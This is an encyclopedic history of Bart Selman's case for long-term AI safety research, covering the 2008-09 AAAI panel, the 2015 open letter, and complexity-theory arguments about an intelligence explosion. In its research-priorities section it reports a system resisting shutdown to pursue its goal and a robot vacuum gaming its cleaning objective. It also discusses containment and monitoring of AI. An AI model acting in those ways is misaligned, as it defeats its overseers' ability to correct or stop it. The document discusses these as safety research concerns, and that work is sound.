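# Bart Selman's case for taking long-term AI safety seriously within mainstream AI research

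## The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, 2008–09

Bart Selman is a computer scientist at Cornell University who has urged colleagues since the mid-2010s to treat the long-term safety of AI as part of their subject. He trained in physics at Delft and in computer science at Toronto, and worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories before moving to Cornell. He works on automated reasoning, search and planning, studying how a program can find a proof or a plan among a vast number of candidates. In 2008 he and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research began a study of AI's long-term future for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society of AI researchers. Horvitz works on how machines should decide under uncertainty. AAAI lists him as its president for 2007–2009, and Selman held the office from 2020 to 2022.

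Part of the panel's subject went back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. This would include designing machines, so it would design better ones than people can. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that since people designed the first machine, a machine better at design than people can design something better than itself, and its successor can repeat the step. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". It would end in superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence well beyond the human level. The accompanying fear is loss of control, where people can no longer correct, redirect or switch off what they have built.

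Few AI researchers took this up. Chalmers remarked that the discussion had moved to internet forums, popular books and a small independent institute, and suspected that its speculative flavour put academics off. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and called the event the Singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the term in a 2005 book. Early forecasts had not helped the idea's standing. Good, for example, had expected the machine before the end of the twentieth century.

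### Twenty-five researchers and a wide remit

Horvitz commissioned the study as AAAI's president and chaired it with Selman. In the terms of reference, which are still on AAAI's website, he asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including machines that match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to the fear that people would lose control of them. The panel was also to consider economic, legal and ethical effects, and anything the field could usefully do in advance, such as setting guidelines for research or policies to constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems. The terms mention Good and Vinge, as well as the Laws of Robotics, Isaac Asimov's rules of conduct for the robots in his stories.

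The 25 members, chairs included, came from the centre of the discipline. Barbara Grosz, David Waltz, Tom Mitchell and Alan Mackworth had all been AAAI presidents before Horvitz. The panel also included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso, but not Vinge or Kurzweil. Wallach and Allen, who had just published a book on machine ethics, the study of how to build moral reasoning into software, noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from that community had attended the panel's meeting. The panel is therefore good evidence of what mainstream AI researchers thought in 2009, but weaker evidence that they fully considered the outside arguments.

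The panel's 25 members split into three groups. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the group on pace, concerns, control and guidelines. Milind Tambe chaired the one on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and Waltz chaired the one on ethical and legal challenges. The members talked by email and telephone for several months, then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California.

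The chairs picked Asilomar partly because it is pleasant and partly for its history. In 1975 molecular biologists met there to decide what to do about recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing together genetic material from different organisms. They had only recently learned to modify genes, had halted some of their own experiments, and needed to agree on conditions for resuming them. The meeting became the standard example of scientists taking responsibility for a technology early.

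In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) likened the panel to the biologists' meeting in two respects. They shared the biologists' goal of social responsibility, and they hoped to produce a document as crisp and as easy for the public to digest. "However, the symbolism stops there," they wrote. The biologists had met during a moratorium, when discoveries were coming fast. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own practitioners openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought that any urgency came from non-experts, for example through Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same name.

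Horvitz and Selman saw some things speeding up. More real-world applications, some of them very large, were coming into use, people were relying more on automation, and toolkits were giving developers outside research access to sophisticated methods. Still, they did not propose a pause or binding rules. In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman summed up the mood as a wish for careful study with "no high urgency for immediate action".

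### The interim report of August 2009

The document is a few pages long and mostly optimistic. Panelists expected AI to do great good in healthcare, transport, education, commerce and science, and they also looked for "rough edges" where the research might cause problems for society.

McAllester's group started with popular fears. Its members thought that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary opportunities and difficulties of using AI. They treated utopian predictions, such as Kurzweil's singularity, and catastrophic ones, such as the robot uprisings of film, as versions of the same story. Both frighten people because they promise radical change, often through machines that escape human control. The group read earlier work on the intelligence explosion and on rules for autonomous systems, some of them close to a formal version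 of Asimov's Laws. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion or a singularity. The panel also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on any large scale.

In the report's next sentence, however, panelists agreed that the field needed more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system means showing, ideally by proof, that its behaviour stays within stated bounds. People who don't believe in superintelligence can still want this, since even an ordinary program that trades shares or flies an aircraft can do something its makers never foresaw. That is probably why a sceptical panel could agree on it.

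Some members went further and asked for research on the explosion itself. They wanted a better definition, and a sorting of the different kinds of accelerating intelligence that the phrase might cover, so that someone could work out how likely each was and what risks it carried. Later work by philosophers bears out the need. Chalmers separated Good's explosion, in which each generation of machines is cleverer, from a "speed explosion", in which each is merely faster. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total never exceeds

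2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Physical limits would end the series, as Chalmers allowed, but perhaps only after machines had become far faster than humans. The calculation includes no gain in intelligence, and Good's argument doesn't depend on machines getting faster.

The rate of growth matters just as much. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), a philosophical critique that opens with the AAAI panel, compares several rates. Machine intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold if it grew by 2 per cent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, where the growth rate itself keeps rising, the same increase takes under 18 months. A person could reasonably expect one of these rates and dismiss another, and a reader of the interim report cannot tell which the panelists doubted.

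McAllester's group also suggested that AI scientists tell people and organisations how unlikely the radical outcomes were, share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", and direct attention back to shorter-term problems that someone could act on. This advice is hard to reconcile with the request for a definition. If part of the panel thought the idea was still too vague for a proper estimate of its likelihood, it was premature to tell people that the likelihood was low.

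Tambe's group changed its name during the study. AAAI listed it under "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, the programme entry for a public briefing at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) on 15 July 2009, described it in much the same way. The August report used the heading "Shorter-Term Challenges". Panel member Barbara Grosz (2015), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, later combined the two as potential disruptive advances "over the short-term". The change matters because Horvitz had asked when AI might succeed, and the published text gives no dates for human-level AI or for anything else.

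The group produced a practical list of research topics. Its members wanted AI methods that would protect people's privacy while still letting services adapt to each user. They also wanted machines that complement people on shared tasks and hand control back and forth smoothly, which requires machines that can explain their reasoning, their goals and how uncertain they are. They discussed malicious use by individuals, organisations and hostile governments. Future malware might learn and reason, study a person or company at length, and then secretly do something harmful. The recommended defence was research in security, cryptography, user modelling and intrusion detection, begun before there was any evidence of such crimes. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such misuse in 2009, though they found it easy to imagine.

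Waltz's group looked at systems that might one day make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as medical treatment and weapons targeting. Members asked whether existing law could cope, and who should be liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw. McAllester's group hoped to reduce such unexpected behaviour through verification. Waltz's group also considered machines that look and act increasingly human. A system that appears to care for someone but feels nothing raises psychological and ethical questions, and the group wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to help with them.

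### Reception

The New York Times covered the panel before the report came out, in a front-page article on Sunday 26 July 2009 headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". In *The Singularity*, Lance Fortnow (2009), a computer scientist who knew several of the panelists, said the article read a bit like bad science fiction. A few weeks later Horvitz and Selman published a document in which the scientists mostly told the public not to worry.

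At least one panelist expected machines to outsmart people. McAllester, who chaired the group on control, told Fortnow that this would definitely happen eventually and could happen within a couple of decades. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and would notice when automated help systems became truly helpful. The next milestone would be an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer turns itself into a better one, which then does the same. This is Good's argument in other words. Fortnow disagreed because he thought no machine could achieve human self-awareness and reasoning.

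*AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, collected other statements by McAllester. In one he called the singularity an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He also wrote that most academic computer scientists dismiss any talk of real success in AI, and that it would be more rational to admit that nobody can predict the date. He expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to serve as a test bed for methods needed in later, more dangerous stages. There was therefore a good deal of disagreement among the panelists despite their "overall skepticism", and the chairs did not set out the minority's case. When Grosz reviewed the study's findings in 2015, she listed disagreements within the field about disruption and loss of control as something AI researchers still had to address.

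People outside the field who took the intelligence explosion seriously had a different complaint. One wrote online that they had found nothing from the panel that justified its position. Judging by the text, the complaint is fair, because Horvitz and Selman never identify the step at which Good's argument fails. They mention a rationale for the scientists' comfort but don't state it. The closest they come is the remark about disappointing progress, which they offered as a reason why AI in 2009 lacked the urgency of genetics in 1975. Slow progress bears far more on when the first ultraintelligent machine might arrive than on what it would do next. In the chairs' defence, they were compressing months of discussion into a few pages for general readers, and they called the result interim.

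They could have given arguments. Thorstad, who is sceptical, argues that sustained, accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim and needs evidence to match. He also draws on the economics of research, where good ideas tend to get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it produced less than one. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving on schedule only because the industry put in vastly more labour and money. If AI research behaves the same way, each generation of machines would face a harder problem than the last, and growth might level off. A defender of Good can reply that machines able to do research would supply the extra labour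 in bulk. The outcome depends on how fast the problems get harder compared with how fast the supply of machine researchers grows. The panelists who asked for technical work on the explosion wanted this kind of analysis, but the report contains none.

In 2012 the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted Horvitz and Selman's interim report (2012), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, with two replies. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, thought the report reflected the disappointment of a field that had waited half a century for a breakthrough and then settled for a narrow idea of what AI was. He thought the breakthrough might well come fairly soon. He looked to brain science for it, and mentioned "deep machine learning", which uses layered architectures somewhat like those of the neocortex. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were plausible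 and to start asking how long people would be able to control them and how to keep them from adversaries. He warned that simply dismissing such scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". The panel's 2009 text does not mention deep learning, but by 2015 Grosz, in a summary of the panel's findings, was giving it as her example of a technical surprise that might bring a jump in capabilities.

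Vinge's reply was much milder and did not challenge the panel's scepticism. He focused on points of agreement, above all the value of better tools for collaboration, which he considered the most important measure for a good outcome. The topics of Tambe's group suited him well, because he had already argued in 1993 that teams of people and computers might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. He added that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the Singularity, because more and more people would join the effort over time, mostly for happy reasons.

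The abstract of the 2012 reprint still describes the panel's final report as not yet issued. AAAI's page on the study, which carries a 2026 copyright date, has only the chairs' report and the slides from the July 2009 briefing, so a final report seems never to have appeared. The panel's members had seen clear value in repeating the exercise, and Grosz traced the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence to the panel. That Stanford programme was set up to convene a new panel at intervals over the next century.

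## The change of mind and the open letter, 2013–2015

In August 2013, the IJCAI conference in Beijing held a ninety-minute panel on what happens if AI research succeeds. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, organised and chaired it. The speakers included Sebastian Thrun, who had sat on the 2008–09 panel, Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, recalled that they argued over whether humanity ever really faces existential threats (threats of extinction or permanent ruin). When one optimist said that disasters only ever destroy some group of people, Bryson answered that groups are getting bigger. In her account, Thrun was extremely optimistic, while Russell wanted AI researchers to organise themselves as scientists working on biological weapons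 had done, and to do better than the physicists.

The session was on a Friday afternoon, after the last contributed talks, so the speakers had wondered whether anyone would come. The hall was full, and more people came than to many of the plenary talks. The turnout is evidence of interest, though those who came may still have thought the danger remote.

### Selman's talk in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. Selman and Horvitz sat on the scientific organising committee with Russell and the three founders of DeepMind, a London company that was trying to build general AI and had been bought by Google a year earlier. The guests included AI researchers, economists, lawyers and people who had been warning about superintelligence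 for years. FLI kept journalists out and let nobody repeat another person's remarks without permission.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Selman's talk on the afternoon of Sunday 4 January, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", which is also the title on his slides. The other speakers were Nick Bostrom, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, and Vernor Vinge was one of the discussants. Selman's 2009 panel had kept its distance from people like these. According to his slides, panelists thought the warnings from outside AI "too alarmist". In Raffi Khatchadourian's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015), Selman recalled the attitude in 2009 more bluntly as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen".

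Five years later, Selman told the conference, "a good fraction of AI researchers" felt differently, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. His main reason was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years of trying. Researchers had spent those decades developing methods for reasoning, search, planning and decision-making, and had assumed that the program would somehow get a description of the world. A planner could work out how to fetch a cup, for example, only if someone had already specified where the cup was, because robots could barely see or hear. Selman said that even Stanley, Thrun's robot car of 2005, drove around "blind". Once a camera and a recognition program can locate the cup, the older methods all become useful in the real world at about the same time. Selman connected this with the symbol-grounding problem, the question of how symbols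 inside a program come to refer to things outside it.

His example was RoboBrain, a project by Ashutosh Saxena and colleagues to build a large store of knowledge that many robots could share. A household robot would learn from video to recognise what people were doing, and anticipate what they would do next so that it could help. It would then use existing planning techniques to assemble sequences of hundreds of actions. Most of the components were old, and perception allowed them to work together.

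The second reason was deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers to find patterns in large amounts of data. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed computers and datasets at least hundreds of times larger to succeed. Selman took their success as support for the roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis" that progress in AI depends largely on computing power. He added that nobody had predicted the advance, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. This matters for how much weight to give the 2009 panel, because its members had relied on their experience of slow progress, and such experience had not helped researchers foresee the success of deep learning.

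Khatchadourian gives another example of this from October 2014, when Tomaso Poggio, an MIT researcher who also went to Puerto Rico, predicted that machines would need at least another twenty years to describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a network that could caption photographs, including one it described as two pizzas on top of a stove. Poggio replied that the network only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He may have been right about that, but his forecast was about when machines would be able to describe images.

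Selman had two more reasons. Through crowdsourcing, people were supplying large amounts of the data machines needed to learn how humans divide up and describe the world. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were also putting money and engineers into the field on an unprecedented scale. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had shown what a large engineering team could do.

He expected the next big change to come from combining perception, learning, inference and planning, but he called this a hypothesis and listed obstacles that might delay it. Nobody knew whether machines could understand the deeper meaning of language or reason with common sense. He borrowed an example from Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." Grammatically, "it" could be the ball or the table. A reader knows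 it is the table, because Styrofoam is weak and a Styrofoam ball would bounce off. If the last word were "steel", "it" would be the ball. To work this out, a reader needs knowledge of materials and collisions that the sentence doesn't contain.

Selman gave no figure for how many colleagues had changed their minds. The New Yorker article offers him some support. In it Tom Mitchell, a member of the 2008–09 panel, said he no longer felt, as he had twenty-five years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in what the field knew. But Khatchadourian wrote of a "respected minority", and found prominent researchers who had not changed their minds. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford said AI was "eons away". Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning, expected it no sooner than 2070. These accounts suggest that by 2015 a researcher could take human-level AI seriously without looking foolish, though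 many still didn't expect it soon.

Selman's reasons also mostly concern when human-level AI might arrive and have little bearing on an intelligence explosion, despite the title of the talk. Better perception and bigger computers could bring human-level machines closer without those machines then improving themselves at a runaway pace. The 2009 report, which was sceptical, had the same gap.

### Why AI needed a different remedy from genetics

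Selman said that more researchers saw human-level AI approaching but that they had no consensus on what to do about it. The 2008–09 panel had chosen Asilomar to recall the biologists' meeting of 1975, and Selman explained why AI could not copy the biologists. The biologists' experiments posed an immediate risk to laboratory workers and the public, so everyone had a reason to agree. They could also deal with a significant part of the danger physically, by containing the experiments and banning certain ones outright.

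AI in 2015 had no comparable experiment to contain. Selman thought researchers could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the technologies inside them would be much harder. Face recognition already existed, and both self-driving cars and automated trading need systems that act on their own. A ban can single out a weapon by its purpose, but the software that steers it has many other uses, most of which people want.

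He thought it more promising for researchers to agree to build safeguards into AI systems to keep their behaviour within acceptable bounds. One kind would be a provable constraint, where the designer shows mathematically that the system cannot do certain things. Selman noted that this would be difficult for new or unpredictable environments. The other would be a separate AI module that watches the main system while it runs. He credited Russell with the idea of making AI friendly by design, and told the audience that all this offered many interesting research problems.

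That last remark suited its audience, because researchers who would resist a ban might welcome a new set of problems, particularly ones close to Selman's own work on automated reasoning. The remedy was also similar to the research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems that the panel had asked for in 2009, but Selman now thought the field might need it sooner. His slides do not cover how to make everyone use the safeguards. Biologists had a reason to follow the 1975 rules because they risked infection if they broke them, but a company that skips a safeguard may just finish sooner.

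### The open letter

The conference led to an open letter, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released on 11 January 2015. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, reported just over 70 signatures. The letter's own page, FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), now lists 11,251.

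The letter is short and mild, and begins from "a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily" and that its effects on society will probably grow. The signatories think the benefits could be huge, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty, so researchers should study how to achieve them while avoiding "potential pitfalls". They recommend more research on making capable AI systems robust and beneficial, adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They name the 2008–09 panel as one of the projects that had begun to widen the field. Until then, AI research had mostly developed techniques that could serve any purpose, just as a planning program works towards whatever goal its user gives it.

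The letter does not mention superintelligence, extinction or the intelligence explosion. It describes progress as "steady", whereas Selman had spoken of dramatic acceleration. This helps explain why Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about superintelligence, could sign it alongside Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning. Etzioni also signed, although he had dismissed the "dystopian vision of AI" as a Frankenstein complex. So did Itamar Arel, who in 2012 had attacked the panel's report for complacency. The thousands of signatures therefore show broad support for the research, but they don't show that the signatories agreed about the danger.

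AAAI's own magazine printed the text at the end of 2015 as a letter to the editor, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* by Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues (2015). It lists ten authors:

- Stuart Russell
- Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI
- Eric Horvitz
- Bart Selman
- Francesca Rossi, then president of IJCAI
- Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind
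- Dileep George and Scott Phoenix of the AI company Vicarious

The same ten people head FLI's list of prominent signatories in the same order, so the byline may not show who wrote what. In Cornell's account, *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research*, Ju (2015) reports that Selman and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes "helped write" the letter. Whatever their share of the writing, the two chairs of a panel that had hoped to reassure the public were now using their own society's magazine to ask for a larger research effort.

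### Verification, validity, security and control

A longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), accompanied the letter and gives the details. It also covers economics, law and ethics, but its core is a list of four ways an AI system can fail its makers, each with its own kind of research.

Verification addresses the question "Did I build the system right?" The example is seL4, a kernel (the central program of an operating system). Its makers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gave them a strong guarantee that it will not crash or perform unsafe operations. AI is harder to verify. An ordinary program runs on a machine that its designer knows completely, but a robot works in surroundings that its designer knows only in part, and it may keep learning after it leaves the laboratory. Russell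 and his co-authors suggest that it may be more practical to prove that a system acts correctly given the information it has.

Validity asks, "Did I build the right system?" A proof about an AI system has the form

if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ.

Here φ is what the designer assumes about the world and ψ is what the designer requires of the system. A system with a perfect proof can still be harmful, because φ may be false or ψ may be the wrong requirement. If someone tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own container, its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. A proof can't reveal this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against. The provable constraints that Selman favoured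 can likewise be no better than the assumptions and requirements that people write down. His worry about unpredictable environments concerns the assumptions, φ.

Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system. The document mentions Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software made public in 2014, and SAFE, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. SAFE aimed to design hardware and software together so that many such flaws could not be exploited. This approach could not remove every weakness, but it could be worth the cost where lives depend on the system.

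The question for control is "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The test case is a self-driving car that has to return control to a person. Designers need to work out when and how the car should do this, and more generally which decisions most need human judgement.

Russell and colleagues then apply the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks. Verification becomes harder if a system rewrites itself, since by Gödel's incompleteness theorem a powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly verify a similar system. Control becomes harder because a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, which would stop it from reaching the goal. They also want research on "containers" for systems that nobody fully trusts, though they allow that containment may prove prohibitively difficult.

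"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justifies starting early by comparing the research to home insurance. Homeowners pay a modest premium without expecting a fire, and early research is likewise worthwhile if the chance of advanced AI is more than negligible. The paper argues that few experts could be confident that it is negligible. It cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This argument is much easier to accept than the one in Selman's talk, because it works even if progress is slow. It does assume that research done now will be useful for machines that don't yet exist. Etzioni had looked into these questions decades before and concluded that they were too remote to think about productively, which challenges that assumption rather than the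 estimate of probability.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark present the document as a "natural continuation" of the 2008–09 panel and similar efforts, and quote the panel's interim report at length. They keep the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, its call for verification research and its request for a better definition of the explosion. They use an ellipsis to cut the panel's doubt that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. They also omit its advice to share the scientists' comfort with the public. They thus adopt the panel's research agenda but leave out most of its reassurance. Horvitz and Selman must have had a chance to object, since the acknowledgements thank both for feedback on the draft.

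### Horvitz and the One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz had meanwhile started the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence to examine AI's effects on people and society. He proposed it in early 2014 to Stanford, which accepted. In the founding memo, *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) explained that the study grew out of the 2008–09 panel, whose questions he thought too large for one meeting. A standing committee would recruit a new study panel every five years, and Stanford would keep a public archive of the results. Grosz chaired the first committee, and Alan Mackworth and Tom Mitchell, also from the 2008–09 panel, served on it with Horvitz.

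"Loss of control of AI systems" is one of the memo's eighteen topics. Horvitz asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might happen, and what research would help prevent them. He also wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and that studies might address them by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible. Under another heading, he worried that premature fear could slow or shut down valuable research. He expected the harm from adopting AI too slowly, for instance in hospitals and on the roads, to continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced.

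Horvitz was more definite in public. In a video reported in the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* in January 2015, he addressed the worry that people might lose control of certain kinds of intelligence and said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He expected researchers to be "very proactive" in how they used AI. The BBC contrasted his view with that of Stephen Hawking, who had said that such machines could end the human race. Both men had just signed the open letter.

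Horvitz gave his reasons in two articles written with Tom Dietterich. In *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post of 26 January, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) called it natural for new technologies to cause new anxieties. In October they published a fuller version, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, arguing that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many problems in learning and reasoning, the work grows so steeply that a far more powerful machine can handle only slightly larger cases. A machine trying to design its successor would meet the same obstacle. This argument gave a reason for the scepticism that the 2009 report had left unexplained. They admitted that nobody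 had studied the matter formally, and that machines redesigning themselves might still make significant jumps in competence.

They judged the risk of losing control "very small and far in the future", but wanted computer scientists to keep investigating it. They pointed out that a system need not be very intelligent to be dangerous if someone gives it control of weapons or financial markets. They thought it more important to work on five nearer risks: software bugs, cyberattacks, instructions that a machine follows too literally, clumsy handovers between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. To illustrate the risk of literal instructions, they imagined a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 mph. They wrote that many stories of runaway superintelligence are variations on this theme. They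 were right about how the trouble starts, but that doesn't settle whether anyone could stop a much more capable machine afterwards, which is what worried Bostrom.

The co-chairs favored similar remedies. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted systems in which a higher-level process monitors the rest, checks its actions against the designer's intentions, and intervenes or raises an alarm, which is a more detailed version of Selman's watching module. Both co-chairs wanted AI researchers to lead the work, and both worried about employment. Selman told Ju that technology had arguably begun to take away more jobs than it created.

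Selman saw dramatic acceleration in AI, while Horvitz and Dietterich saw "slow, yet steady progress" on separate abilities and surprisingly little on general intelligence. Their audiences may partly explain the difference, since Selman was speaking privately to people who already cared about the subject and Horvitz was answering alarming headlines. They also had different reasons for doing the research. Horvitz, who had known Good personally, told Khatchadourian that an intelligence explosion was worth examining "even if you thought these were crazy or low-probability scenarios". He already thought so in 2009, whereas Selman had since changed his mind. By August 2015, Selman and Gomes had a grant from FLI to study whether and when machines could surpass human intelligence.

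## How far machine intelligence could grow: Selman's arguments, 2015–2019

In 2015, FLI gave Selman and Gomes a grant of $24,950, about 0.25% of the $10 million that Elon Musk had donated for safety research. Their project, "Scaling-up AI Systems: Insights From Computational Complexity", was about whether progress will speed up further once machines reach the human level, and how soon superhuman systems will follow. Neither the 2009 report nor Selman's Puerto Rico talk had really argued about these questions. According to the project summary in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Bart Selman*, Selman planned to use complexity theory to predict whether superhuman thinking was feasible, and how quickly it might come, for different categories of cognition.

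The summary also refers to a "general consensus" among AI researchers that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades, at least on a range of tasks. Surveys from those years found no such consensus.

### Complexity as a brake

An example invented for this report shows why complexity matters here. Suppose a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, and a machine can solve sizes up to n = 50 in a day. Each extra unit of size doubles the work, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so a machine a thousand times faster gets only to about n = 60. If another problem takes n³ steps and the first machine's limit is again 50, the faster machine gets to 500, because making the problem ten times larger multiplies the work by 10³, or 1,000.

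If designing a better machine is like the first problem, each generation in Good's chain of self-improving machines can be a thousand times faster than the last and still get only ten units further. If it is like the second, the same speedup takes each generation ten times as far. Nobody knows which comparison is closer, or whether designing intelligence is a single problem with a single growth rate.

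In 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz had used the first argument against an intelligence explosion. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales developed it more fully in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), adding that some problems are undecidable, so no amount of speed will solve them. Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) connects the limit with the best-known open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n, such as n³, where n is the size of the input. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, large instances of some problems can only ever be solved approximately.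 Yampolskiy concludes that better answers to those problems would then come from more hardware, not higher intelligence.

Every known method for solving the hardest logical reasoning problems needs exponentially many steps, but Selman's own figures are a good reason not to conclude too much from this. He said in *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences* (Creighton 2018) that the best reasoning programs of about 25 years earlier could combine 200 or 300 facts, and that current ones could combine millions. If the programs had needed 2ⁿ steps to combine n facts, and computers had doubled in speed every two years, the limit would have risen from 300 facts to only about 312 in 25 years.

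They did far better because complexity theorists usually measure the worst case, the hardest problem of each size, and most real problems are easier. Selman and Gomes had studied one reason for this with the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, who also joined the FLI project. In a 2003 paper they described "backdoor variables", a small set of unknowns that, once settled, make the rest of a problem easy. Selman, Gomes and Williams (2017), in *Scaling-up AI Systems*, say that a few dozen such variables can often account for the behaviour of a problem with millions. With thirty yes-or-no variables in the backdoor, a program that knows which they are has about a billion combinations to try. A computer can try that many, but not the two to the power of a million combinations that a million variables allow.

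Their slides also list deep learning among the NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP, and place games like Go higher still. The result about Go strictly applies to boards of ever-increasing size, not the usual 19 by 19. Even so, engineers train large networks successfully without finding the best possible one, and in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol without solving Go, because it only had to play better than a person. Walsh accepts that much of AI consists of rules of thumb for problems that are intractable in the worst case, but he replies that rules of thumb have limits too, and that some problems are hard even to approximate well.

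Computational complexity does limit machines, but it limits people too. A scheduling problem that no possible computer could solve is also beyond any human planner, so its difficulty is no reason to expect machines to stop just above the human level. Complexity could make Good's intelligence explosion a long, gradual process and still allow machines to become far more intelligent than people.

### Understanding or trust

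Selman presented the project at FLI's second conference in January 2017. The slides give no estimate of how fast superhuman AI would follow human-level AI. By then the three researchers were asking whether people could understand such machines. They hypothesized that even as machines took on harder classes of problems, they might still be able to explain their answers by listing the few backdoor variables that determined them.

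Selman and colleagues proposed a test case from mathematics. It concerns rows of +1s and −1s in which the running total of all the terms, of every second term, of every third term, and so on, always stays between −2 and +2. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a reasoning program to show that such a row can have 1,160 terms but not 1,161. This settled one case of a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in the 1930s, but the proof filled 8 gigabytes. Selman and colleagues asked whether a version that people could follow existed, and guessed that it did. Terence Tao had proved the general conjecture by ordinary mathematics in 2015, though his argument does not produce the number 1,161.

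A year later Gomes and Selman were less hopeful. Their essay "The Need for Trustworthy AI" appeared in *Control and Responsible Innovation*, The Hastings Center's 2018 report on three workshops that Selman had chaired with Russell, the legal scholar Gary Marchant and the machine ethicist Wendell Wallach. Gomes and Selman now thought people would never fully understand an analysis that involved far more dimensions than a human mind can hold. Machines could offer partial explanations, but society would need other grounds for trusting them.

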